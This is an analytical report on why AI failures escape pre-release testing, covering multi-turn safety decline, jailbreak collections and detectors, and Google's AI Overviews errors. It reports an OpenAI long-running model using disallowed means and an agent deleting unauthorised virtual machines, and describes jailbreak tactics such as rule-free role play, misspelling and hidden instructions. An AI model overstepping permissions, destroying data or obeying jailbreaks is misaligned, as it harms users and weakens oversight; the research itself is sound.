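Another case raises the question of whether long, intense use is unusual. Allan Brooks alleges that ChatGPT drew him into delusions although he had no history of mental illness. In Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), his lawyers argue that this was a predictable result of OpenAI's design choices and its decision to cut safety testing short, not "an unforeseen edge case". These are allegations, and Tech Justice Law was still filing new suits against OpenAI in October 2026.

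### Failure rates turn by turn

A long conversation is more likely to include an unsafe reply than a short one, even if the failure rate per reply stays constant. If every reply has a 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is about 40% over 50 replies. The failure rate per reply may also rise as the conversation goes on.

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured the rate per reply on three downloadable models. Each conversation began with one of two harmful requests, for specialised medical advice or for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request. For the shorter conversations, they generated two versions of every message, which produced 2,048 possible conversations per run. For the longer ones, they followed 2,500 separate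 conversations for each model and request. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labelled every reply.

| Model and request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
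| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Between two-thirds and three-quarters of the total decline had happened by the sixth reply, so a developer could have found this weakness without running 50-turn conversations.

The classifier generally scored the simulated user's later messages as milder, while the model's replies got worse, so the latest message alone doesn't explain the decline. Earlier concessions may make further ones more likely. But a user can still pursue a harmful goal with a mild follow-up, and Salmani and Lewis did not separate the effect of length from the effects of repetition and earlier replies. They used only two requests and no human graders. Most users also don't spend 50 messages pressing for information about weapons, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary conversations.

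*TAF-MED* (2026) tested 4,000 three-turn conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves. The share of replies with unsafe medical guidance rose from 26.4% on the first turn to 63.0% on the second, then fell to 53.1% on the third. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 1,789 later produced an unsafe one, 1,565 of them on the second turn. One model gave fewer unsafe first replies than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% against 33.8%), but 96.2% of its conversations that began safely later included an unsafe reply, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Comparing only first replies would therefore have favored the model that was less safe over a whole conversation.

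The rate of unsafe replies also depended heavily on the user's follow-up. After a safe first reply, the second was unsafe 79.9% of the time when the user compared themselves with other people, but 21.5% of the time when the user asked about pharmacies or how to obtain something. The number of turns is therefore a crude measure of risk, and a test with one fixed follow-up could miss most of the unsafe replies.

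*SafeMT* (2025) reports that models that accept both images and text give more harmful replies in longer dialogues. For some models, harmful replies increased markedly between a single prompt and two turns. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) describes 150 simulated mental health conversations of up to 20 rounds with three models. Violations were widespread and came sooner when the simulated patient adapted to the model's replies. Tests in Chinese had a significantly higher failure rate, so long conversations in other languages may be a further gap in testing.

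### Real histories and ordinary tasks

*DelusionEval* replays 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, rather than inventing users. Each current model answers every user message in turn, but the history always contains the original chatbot's replies instead of the model's own. The main test uses up to 20 messages at a time. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

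In these conversations, an extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points and the rate of replies that encouraged a personal bond by about six. The extra messages had no clear effect on flattery or on actively helping with harm. The histories come from people who were already harmed, so the absolute rates are far too high to represent general use, and a conversation with a current model might never have reached the same point.

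PPC Land reports on a lawsuit in which parents allege that GPT-4o considered only a limited stretch of recent conversation, so it no longer took into account its earlier warnings to their son. This is nearly the opposite of the problem in *DelusionEval*, where more history made some replies worse. Both could happen in different products, because a long history might weaken a safeguard or contain the warning that keeps it working. A developer could test this by running the same late message with the full history, with only recent messages, and with the earlier warnings restored.

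Length also affects performance on ordinary tasks. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of writing and coding task, giving the instructions either all at once or in pieces over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces. The models' best attempts got only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew a lot. The models often guessed at missing details, offered a complete solution too early and then kept relying on it.

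The comparison changes more than length, because a model that receives an instruction in pieces has to work with incomplete information. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that the simulated users were unrealistically passive and never corrected a wrong assumption. In its experiments, adding a step that rewrites the user's messages to make the intention clear recovered much of the lost performance. Real users do sometimes correct a model, as OpenAI's earthquake example shows, but many leave without doing so. Either way, giving an incomplete instruction and adding to it later is an ordinary way to use a chatbot.

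The decline is not inevitable. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) reports that a purpose-built safety system performed no significantly differently in conversations of 11 to 18 turns than in shorter ones. The range is narrow, and failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, but the system checks for risk throughout the conversation instead of relying only on the chatbot's training. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes more than 50,000 multi-turn conversations simulated by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions, but most still helped too readily with tasks such as farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent.

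### How common long conversations are

Most conversations in public logs are short. In Potts and Sudhof's WildChat sample, 63% contained a single user message. But Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, note that real conversations often run to tens or hundreds of rounds. Their 19 participants, all of whom reported psychological harm, had exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots, an average of more than 20,000 each. We can't infer typical use from this group, but one such person exchanges as many messages as thousands of people who each ask a single question.

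The share of traffic that is "long" depends on whether one counts conversations or replies. Suppose 99% of conversations have two replies and 1% have 100. The long conversations contain about a third of all replies. If those replies also fail twice as often, 1% of conversations produce about half of all failures. In a sample of one reply per conversation, only 1% of the replies would come from long conversations.

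The numbers are invented, because none of the developers' accounts discussed here gives failures by conversation length. OpenAI could easily produce such a table from the logs and graders it already has, but the table wouldn't establish whether long conversations cause failures. Moore and colleagues found that messages expressing romantic interest or friendship tended to come before much longer conversations. A chatbot that flatters someone may keep that person talking, so a failure can make a conversation longer as well as result from its length. Salmani and Lewis avoid this problem by fixing the length in advance.

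### OpenAI's long-running model

For an agent, the equivalent of a long conversation is a task with hundreds or thousands of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was designed to work without supervision for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. In limited use by OpenAI staff, the model sometimes pursued its task by means that its instructions or technical restrictions did not allow. OpenAI's existing tests had not detected this behaviour, and the company paused access.

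It then built new tests from the incidents. It also found that its models retained instructions less well over long runs, and trained the new model to retain them better. A new monitor checked the whole sequence of actions rather than each action separately, because every step can seem acceptable even when the overall result is not. The monitor could pause a session and alert the user.

OpenAI checked the monitor by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be low severity. The company restored limited access and reported in July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in several weeks. It did not say how many sessions that covered, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. The replayed tasks also resemble the incidents that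 led to the new tests, and another kind of long task might cause a different failure.

The original tests were designed for models that worked for shorter periods, so this case is most naturally classed as untested input. The wider testing process still worked, because the small staff trial exposed the fault before the model's public release. OpenAI concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", which is true of the particular actions the model took. The need for longer tests was easier to foresee, because the company had built the model to run for longer. OpenAI now says that tests should match the length of real runs.

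### Agents that delete data

Deleting data is a more familiar fault, and OpenAI's April 2026 safety report for GPT-5.5 already included a test for it. GPT-5.5 failed this test about two-thirds less often than GPT-5.2-Codex, an earlier coding model, and could undo the damage about half the time. It scored about 94% on another test, which measured whether it asked for confirmation before acting.

OpenAI's report on the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, describes a case from a replay of internal coding work. The user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a larger one. The agent could not find their names where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking. It shut down active programs and removed working copies of code, then acknowledged that it might have destroyed unsaved work on one of them. The agent stopped after the user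 objected.

Clearing away old machines is a routine request. Here the names did not match, which is less routine but still happens often enough in real offices. As with ChatGPT's Excel macro, one question to the user could have prevented the mistake. A test could cover this by deliberately giving the agent the wrong name.

OpenAI also knew about the fault before most people could encounter it, because its replay had already pointed to an increase in such actions. The fault is therefore better labelled "known and released". The failure rate on a dedicated test had fallen for GPT-5.5, but that did not ensure that the next model would be safer.

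A rare mistake is more likely to appear in a long session than in a short test. If an agent wrongly deletes something once in 10,000 actions, a 20-action test will reveal the problem about once in 500 runs, while a 1,000-action session has about a 10% chance of including a wrong deletion. Users with long sessions can therefore lose data much more often than the tests would suggest, even if the agent doesn't become less careful over time.

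### Rare inputs or expensive tests

Long tests do require more computation. A model has to process the conversation so far to answer each message, so checking all 50 replies in a 50-turn conversation means processing 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 turns of text, unless the software stores earlier work. *DelusionEval* limited its main test to 20 messages partly because longer histories were significantly more expensive. Personal details also could not be reliably removed from longer transcripts, a problem that more computing power alone would not solve.

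For chatbots, though, cost doesn't justify testing only single messages. *TAF-MED* found most of its failures with one follow-up, and Salmani and Lewis found most of the decline within six replies. Their long experiment covered 15,000 conversations and 765,000 replies, though with fairly small models. A company with hundreds of millions of users can run tests on the scale that two university researchers and a nonprofit managed. Developers have started to do so. In December 2025, Anthropic described how it separately tests Claude on single messages, multi-turn conversations and continuations of real older conversations about suicide and self-harm. However, it runs these tests without Claude's usual system prompt, so they measure the model more than the product.

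Agents that work for days take even longer to test. A developer needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of runs. If each run takes three days, that is 900 days of computing, or nine days with 100 copies running at once, not counting the time needed to read the results. Developers can shorten the work by starting a test from a saved point late in a run, much as *DelusionEval* starts from an existing conversation, but this has the same drawback.

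Multi-turn use is therefore common, and test designers left much of it out. Very long, intense conversations are less common, but Microsoft had publicly identified long sessions as a problem in 2023, so later developers had good reason to expect trouble with them. Crisis conversations combine a rare subject with a length that short tests don't cover. Whether testing covered these conversations depends on how narrowly the region of inputs is defined. OpenAI had tested self-harm and obtained a perfect score, but a perfect score on single messages provides almost no evidence about self-harm after hours of conversation.

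### New abilities and new kinds of use

Tests lack some kinds of input because nobody could have used a model that way before. OpenAI's earlier agents tended to stop and return to the user when they met an obstacle, so logs of their sessions end at the point where the long-running model carried on. Replaying those sessions would give the new model the same starting point, but the logs would not include the requests users make once they know an agent can work for a week. The WildChat forecasts were already weak for agent-related faults because the old data contained too little tool use.

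Good–Turing estimates do not help here, because a sample of last month's traffic contains no information about requests that people will send only after a new feature appears. This seems to be a larger problem for language models than it was for the software that Gazzola and colleagues studied, where such faults were rare. A more persistent model can change what people attempt with all their tools, whereas a new plugin changes one program.

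Memory is another source of inputs that testing can miss. When ChatGPT can use information from earlier conversations, a test that starts with an empty history no longer represents every user's experience. OpenAI noted in May 2026 that a request may look harmless unless it is read alongside signs of distress in an earlier conversation. It introduced short "safety summaries" to carry such signs into later conversations. In tests across several conversations, safe replies from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for threats to others.

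*DelusionEval* hints at how much this surrounding context may matter. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the old transcripts without ChatGPT's memory or standing instructions, 50.3% of its replies showed delusion-linked behaviour, compared with 86.2% of the original chatbots' replies. Part of the difference arose because the researchers had picked conversations in which the original replies were harmful. The missing memory and instructions may explain some of the rest.

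A developer can still prepare for a new ability by identifying which limits it removes, such as how long a task can last or how much of a user's past the model can see, and testing well beyond the old limits. Limited trials supply the first real examples, but they are usually too small to show rare faults. A monitor that can stop a run matters more for those faults than any test the developer ran beforehand.

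## What public jailbreak collections show

Some people deliberately look for inputs that a developer didn't test. They write jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as a plan for fraud. Researchers have collected thousands of these prompts from forums, chat logs and competitions. Developers don't publish all the jailbreaks they test against, so outsiders can't count how many of the public ones were missing from those tests. But outsiders can compare public jailbreaks with published test and training sets, and check how well defences based on older jailbreaks handle newer ones.

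### Forums, chat logs and competitions

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, mostly on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. Users of these sites had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The researchers used an algorithm to sort these jailbreaks into 131 groups by similarity of wording. In one of the best-known groups, the user asks the model to play a character with no rules. In others, the user claims special privileges or asks for the answer as part of a story. Groups with fewer than nine prompts circulated for 42 days on average, and those with more than nine for 208 days.

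*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) draws on WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users had no instructions to attack a model. The researchers took single-message conversations that a moderation tool had flagged, sent the messages to a lightly safety-trained model, and kept the 16,854 that drew a harmful answer. They read about 200 of these and identified 35 tactics, then had GPT-4 label the rest and name any new tactics it found. After merging those with similar definitions, they had 5,688 tactics.

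More recent collections come mostly from organised attacks. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, had 48 students attack a small Italian model, which produced 1,364 dialogues and 185 successes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest, held in March and April of that year, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Some participants typed their attacks directly, while others hid instructions in material the agent would read, such as a log file. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) covers a later contest on the same platform that concentrated on hidden instructions, with 13 models and 37 target behaviours.

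### Tactics that earlier sets lacked

*WildTeaming at Scale* gives the most direct comparison between jailbreaks from real use and those in earlier collections.

| Source | Prompts examined | Distinct tactics | Tactics per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two chat logs | 16,854 | 5,688 | 6.3 |
| Forum jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues | 666 | 510 | 6.6 |
| TrustLLM, a public test set | 1,400 | 280 | 3.2 |
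| Three programs that write jailbreaks | about 400 each | 118 to 162 | 3.9 to 4.7 |
| Three public safety-training sets | 500 each | 66 to 84 | 1.8 to 2.1 |

The smaller sources together contain at most about 1,400 distinct tactics, so at least three-quarters of the tactics in the logs must be missing from these samples. That figure mostly reflects the size of the samples, which are far too small to contain thousands of tactics. Comparing the number of tactics per prompt is fairer, and it suggests that real jailbreaks combine about three times as many tactics as the training examples do.

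The logs don't cover each other well either. The researchers found 2,526 tactics in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 3,903 in WildChat, but only 741 appear in both. A developer who had tested every jailbreak in WildChat would therefore still have missed about 71% of the tactics in LMSYS-Chat-1M. However, that percentage depends on how finely the researchers divided the tactics, which include asking politely and requesting a particular writing style.

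Giarrusso and colleagues used a much coarser division of seven families, such as role play, persuasion and disguised text. Every dialogue fitted one of these families or one of two extra categories, ready-made automatic triggers and plain requests. This is weak evidence that the students invented nothing new, because the researchers refined the scheme using the same dialogues.

A tester may also have tried every part of a jailbreak without trying the combination. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a proposed standard for testing models, notes that people usually build a jailbreak from several techniques. Its own list of techniques comes largely from public sources and is not meant to be exhaustive. Even the 35 tactics that the WildTeaming researchers identified by hand allow about 1.6 million combinations of six. No developer can test them all, even if every tactic is familiar.

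### How long a public jailbreak keeps working

Shen and colleagues chose five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups and combined them with 390 questions that OpenAI's rules did not allow. They tested the combinations on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and also asked the questions without a jailbreak.

| GPT-3.5 version (2023) | Plain questions answered | Average with a jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
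|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| 13 June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The jailbreak prompts' success rate hardly changed between March and June, although the earliest group had been public since January. If OpenAI knew about those prompts by June, their continued success was a known fault, not the result of untested inputs.

By November most of the prompts had stopped working. The model refused even to add one and one when the question came inside a blocked prompt, so the researchers suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the jailbreak itself. Randomly misspelling 5% of the words raised the average success rate from 10.3% to 38.8%. A misspelled copy counts as a new failure under the rule that Li and colleagues suggest, because the existing fix did not prevent it, but a tester who groups prompts by tactic would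 count it as an old one.

Old jailbreaks can also work on other companies' models. In the student challenge, prompts from the no-rules character group succeeded in 7 of 22 dialogues, more than two years after the first of these prompts appeared. The target was a small research model, so this doesn't show that the same prompts still worked on ChatGPT.

The 2025 contest gives better evidence about newer models. Its organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that were not in the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attacks. Some attacks were templates that needed only a different harmful request each time, and one of these worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

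Developers could have found many of these failures by replaying attacks that had already worked on other models. Every model in the contest failed repeatedly, including several unreleased ones. For those models, the contest was a form of pre-release testing, and any weakness it exposed that the developer left in place was "known and released".

### Detectors trained on earlier jailbreaks

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how quickly examples of jailbreaks go out of date. They trained a detector on one month of examples from early 2023 to separate jailbreaks from ordinary requests, then ran it on the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining the detector every week on its own labels cut the overall share missed from 4.2% to 0.3%, with both versions wrongly flagging 0.1% of ordinary requests.

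This suggests that most later jailbreaks resembled earlier ones, but the 5.5% is not an estimate of how many tactics were new. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks come from 76 prompts on the website JailbreakChat. For each day, the researchers drew ten prompts at random, favouring those with many or rapidly rising votes, and added different harmful requests. The same popular prompts therefore appear many times. The researchers also left out long conversations and tricks that work for only one request.

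The detector also had an easier task than a developer does. It had to distinguish jailbreaks from everyday questions, whereas a developer needs the model to respond safely, and a model may still obey a jailbreak that a detector would recognise.

Entirely different attacks were much harder to detect. Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak that were absent from its training data, and it caught 9% of one kind and 12% of the other. A second method looked for the effect of a jailbreak instead of familiar wording. It replaced the harmful request in a suspicious prompt with ten others and checked whether a model answered them, which caught 40% and 59%. The researchers consider computer-generated attacks less common in practice because they are expensive and require expertise.

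A detector can also miss attacks that use familiar tactics, even when it has a description of those tactics. Giarrusso and colleagues showed GPT-5 only the users' messages from 91 successful attacks. It recognised 66% as jailbreak attempts, or 78% when they also gave it a description of the known tactics.

### Why collections overstate new tricks

Attackers choose prompts they think a developer has overlooked, and they abandon those that fail. Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks that did not spread widely usually disappeared soon after their creation. JailbreakChat ranked prompts by users' votes, the WildTeaming researchers kept only messages that drew a harmful answer, and the 2025 contest offered $171,800 in prizes for successful attacks. Ordinary failures, such as a false date or a broken spreadsheet macro, never enter these collections.

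New jailbreaks can make up a much larger share of a public collection than of a model's harmful answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 harmful answers, of which 900 follow plain requests, 70 follow familiar jailbreaks and 30 follow new ones. New jailbreaks account for 3% of all the harmful answers and 30% of those that involve a jailbreak. If the 70 familiar cases use only ten different prompts, the 30 new cases each use a different one, and a website lists each prompt once, new jailbreaks make up 75% of the list.

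How collectors remove duplicates also affects the count. The organisers of the 2026 contest removed only exact copies of an attack on the same model and behaviour. A copy with one comma changed would count as a separate attack, so the number of successful attacks can't be treated as the number of new tactics.

Some jailbreaks recorded as successful did not make the model fail. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The success rate was 96% when they counted every reply without a standard refusal phrase, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the reply answered the request. Of 50 replies checked from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. A developer who relied on the 96% figure might spend months fixing a very minor weakness.

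### Harmful answers to plain requests

While looking for harmless conversations to include in their dataset, Piet and colleagues had a small model, Mistral, answer about 19,700 prompts from WildChat. A moderation tool flagged about 1,200 of the answers. When they read the prompts behind the flagged answers, they found that only 54 of them (4.5%) were jailbreaks.

The other 95% were not all harmful answers to plain requests. At the tool's measured false-alarm rate of 1.14%, a little over 200 flags would be mistakes. Some prompts may have contained tricks too specific to meet the researchers' definition of a jailbreak. Mistral also had less thorough safety training than leading commercial models. Even so, jailbreaks probably account for a small minority of the harmful answers in this sample.

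Plain requests succeeded less often when people were trying to break a model. In the student challenge, only 7 of the 185 successes (4%) came from plain requests, with no jailbreak technique. The students tried plain requests in just 110 dialogues, and 6.4% of those succeeded, compared with 14.2% of the other dialogues.

How much a jailbreak helps depends on the request. In the tests on the March version of GPT-3.5, plain questions about political lobbying succeeded 97% of the time, and adding a jailbreak lowered this to 90%. For fraud, a jailbreak raised the success rate from 0.7% to 63%. The 41% average for plain questions includes legal and financial advice, which OpenAI's rules restricted at the time but few people would call dangerous.

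A plain request may also succeed if someone repeats it. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to Llama 2-7B, an old and fairly small model. None succeeded on the first try. When the researchers asked for 100 answers to each, their grading model flagged at least one answer as harmful for half the requests.

If every try had the same chance of success, a rate of only 0.7% would produce this result. A developer who tried each of the 50 requests once would then see no failures 71% of the time, so failures after release would come from too few samples in testing. A grader that wrongly counted 0.7% of safe answers as successes would also report success on half of the requests, even if the model never failed. The researchers noted that some answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request, so people would need to check the answers to tell these explanations apart.

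### Jailbreaks in ordinary traffic

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports a survey in which 168 men and 60 women said they had tried a jailbreak at least once. They were roughly a quarter of the chatbot users surveyed, since the published percentages imply that about 900 took part. Their reasons included curiosity, entertainment and wanting information that the chatbot had refused to give.

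Jailbreaks are a much smaller share of conversations. The 54 that Piet and colleagues found make up 0.27% of their WildChat sample. This is a minimum, because they looked for jailbreaks only in conversations where Mistral's answer had been flagged.

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) give a much higher figure in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. They counted any conversation with a toxic user message as an attempted jailbreak, and found that 5% of 2.2 million conversations from six public collections qualified. In about a third of these, or 1.6% of the total, the model's reply was also toxic. Under this definition, swearing at the chatbot counts as an attempted jailbreak, but politely asking for help with a scam does not. Two of the collections also come from events at a hacking conference.

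The definition probably also explains why Creo and colleagues found attempted jailbreaks hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, since many of the toxic conversations probably contain no trick. By contrast, the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected from forums were 1.5 times as long as other shared prompts.

Even if every jailbreak attempt in the WildChat sample had succeeded, there would have been only 274 successful jailbreaks per 100,000 conversations. The four honesty faults in OpenAI's replay study added up to about 1,035 flags per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. The figures come from different years and services, but they suggest that jailbreaks cause a fairly small share of all failures in ordinary chat.

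These rates leave out attacks on agents in which the user is not the attacker. In the 2025 contest, instructions hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. Searching only users' messages in the logs would miss the hidden instructions, because the user may have asked only for a summary of an email that contained them.

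## Incident reports and Google's AI Overviews

Public jailbreak collections contain mostly unusual prompts because people set out to write them. Reports of everyday failures can have a similar bias, since people have to notice a failure and decide to report it. A dispute over Google's AI Overviews shows how this bias can mislead. AI Overviews are answers that a version of Google's Gemini model writes from web pages, and they appear above the usual search results. Google launched them in the United States in May 2024, and within about two weeks people were sharing the strangest answers.

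### Rocks and glue

Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post from that month, attributes the errors mainly to searches that people rarely make. Its best-known example is "How many rocks should I eat?", which practically nobody had typed into Google before the answer went viral. Few web pages discuss the question seriously, which Google calls a "data void". The overview relied on a satirical piece that mentioned it on a geological software company's website.

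Before the launch, Google red-teamed the feature, evaluated it on samples of typical queries and tried it on a share of live searches. Such samples would almost never include a question about eating rocks, so this failure probably came from an untested input. Google could more easily have tested a broader category in advance, such as questions whose best match online is a joke. Its fix was equally broad, limiting the use of satire and humour in general.

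Another well-known answer recommended glue for keeping cheese on a pizza, an idea from a discussion forum. The question was about an ordinary cooking problem, and the mistake came from using a sarcastic source. Google also admitted that a few overviews were based on misreadings of web pages, which could happen with any query.

Some people typed nonsense to provoke bad answers, and some of the most alarming screenshots, such as one about smoking while pregnant, were fake. Google may well be right that most of the genuine errors people shared came from odd searches. But people share screenshots that are funny or shocking, so these errors are poor evidence about the ones nobody shared.

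Google also said that it had found a violation of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. A violation means content that is harmful, obscene or otherwise against the rules. A wrong date would not normally count, so the figure is not an error rate. Each distinct query also counts once, however many people typed it. The figure appears in a passage about monitoring feedback and outside reports. If Google counted only violations found through that monitoring, it missed those that nobody reported.

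Google said its AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the older boxes that quote an answer from a web page, but gave no percentage for either. If Google made this comparison before the launch, it knew roughly how often ordinary answers were wrong and accepted that rate, which would make those errors "known and released".

### Health questions that people do ask

In January 2026, Google removed AI Overviews for certain searches about liver tests after an investigation by the Guardian. According to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026), the overviews had given normal ranges without explaining that these depend on age, sex and ethnicity. Someone who has just received a blood test result might easily search for the normal range.

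A test set of common health questions could include this search and still miss the fault. The numbers may match those on a reputable page, so a grader who checked only the numbers could pass the answer. The failure therefore most likely came from behaviour that the tests did not measure, although Google has not said what its health tests contained.

IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that slightly reworded versions of the searches could still produce an overview. Those overviews were not necessarily wrong, but the removal covered a very narrow range of wordings. In 2024, Google said it does not simply fix queries one by one. In 2026, it declined to comment on individual removals and said it acts when overviews lack context or fall short of its policies.

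The Guardian's examples show that common questions can produce bad answers, but not how often they do. *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (Bonggolto, 2026) describes a larger investigation in July 2026, in which the nonprofit Common Sense Media ran more than 2,600 searches from children's accounts and analysed over 2,100 AI responses. The nonprofit rated the risk to children "unacceptable", and Google disputed its findings. The rating doesn't show how often answers are wrong either, because it combines false information with quite different problems, such as doing children's homework for them.

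### Three larger measurements

*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined answers about pregnancy and baby care. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) collected overviews for trending US searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes in detail a third test, which the AI company Oumi ran for the New York Times.

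| Study | Searches | Grader | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu, Baumann and colleagues | 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care | People | Overview and featured snippet inconsistent on 33% of pages that had both |
| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending queries, which produced 7,583 overviews | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 11.0% of claims not consistently supported by the cited pages, including 2.7% that a cited page contradicted |
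| Webb | 1,609 factual questions from a public test set | GPT-5 | 9% of overviews wrong |

The pregnancy study weakens Google's comparison with snippets. The two features disagreed a third of the time, so doing as well as a snippet is not very reassuring, though the study doesn't establish which answer was wrong when they disagreed. Only 11% of the overviews included any medical safeguard. The queries came from a public collection of Bing searches that leaves out infrequent ones to protect privacy, so the problems arose on questions that several people had asked.

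Faults were also spread across topics in trending searches, which are popular by definition. After Xu and colleagues allowed for weather forecasts and other information that changes by the hour, about 5% to 14% of claims were unsupported in 18 of 19 topics. However, half of the searches were about sport, and the researchers note that their sample may not represent rarer queries.

An unsupported claim isn't always false. The researchers did not read cited pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the 11.0% would fall to about 5.3%. Two people checked 100 of the grader's verdicts and agreed with 98.

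Health had the highest share of supported claims of any topic, at 94.8%. This may not contradict the Guardian's findings, because the sample contained only 74 health overviews and a claim can be supported by a cited page and still be bad medical advice. The liver test ranges could have passed this check if a cited page gave the same numbers.

Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions that OpenAI wrote. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports 4,326 searches and a rise in accuracy from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, after Google moved to a newer model. The 91% figure covers only 1,609 questions because Oumi dropped those for which it could not reliably collect an overview and its sources. On 158 questions that Oumi could compare directly, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%. People checked only a small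 sample of the graders' decisions.

Google objected that SimpleQA does not represent what people search for and that some of its reference answers are wrong. Google prefers a corrected version it made, which keeps about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on the two versions. A three-point difference is fairly large when the measured error rate is only nine percent.

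Popular Science's *Study: Google's AI Overviews show millions of wrong answers every hour* (2026) also quotes Google spokesperson Ned Adriance, who called most of the examples "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do". The quote follows a passage about people planting false information online, so he may have meant those examples rather than the whole test.

Google's objection to SimpleQA is reasonable, because a model may make more mistakes on deliberately difficult trivia than on everyday searches. The objection does not apply to the other two studies, which used real searches, but neither measured how often an overview gives the wrong answer. None of the three compared common searches with rare ones, so they can't show what share of errors comes from rare searches.

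### What a small rate means at Google's scale

Google executive Debbie Weinstein says the company handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, which works out to about 13.7 billion a day. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) gives two outside estimates of the share of searches that produce an overview, 43% and 48%. At 43%, Google would show about 5.9 billion overviews a day.

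| Assumed share of overviews with a fault | Faulty overviews per day |
|---|---|
| 9%, as on SimpleQA | about 530 million |
| 1% | about 59 million |
| 0.1% | about 5.9 million |
| 1 in 7 million | about 840 |

The last row uses Google's 2024 limit for policy violations and assumes it also holds per search, which Google has not claimed. It counts a different kind of fault from the first row, so both could be accurate. A company can describe a serious fault as extremely rare while its product gives millions of people a wrong date or dose.

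The first row is the least certain, because it applies the error rate for difficult questions to all searches. Chandler (2026) does the same in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* and gives an upper figure of 225 billion false summaries a year. That matches an error rate of 9% if half of all searches show an overview. Even if overviews were wrong only a tenth as often for everyday questions, there would be more than 50 million wrong overviews a day.

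Weinstein says that 15% of each day's searches, or about 2 billion, are ones nobody has typed before. No test set can contain all of them word for word, though many are probably new wordings of familiar questions. To account for half of all errors, these searches would need an error rate nearly six times that of the rest. Google could compare the two rates using its logs, but it has not published such a comparison.

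### What incident databases record

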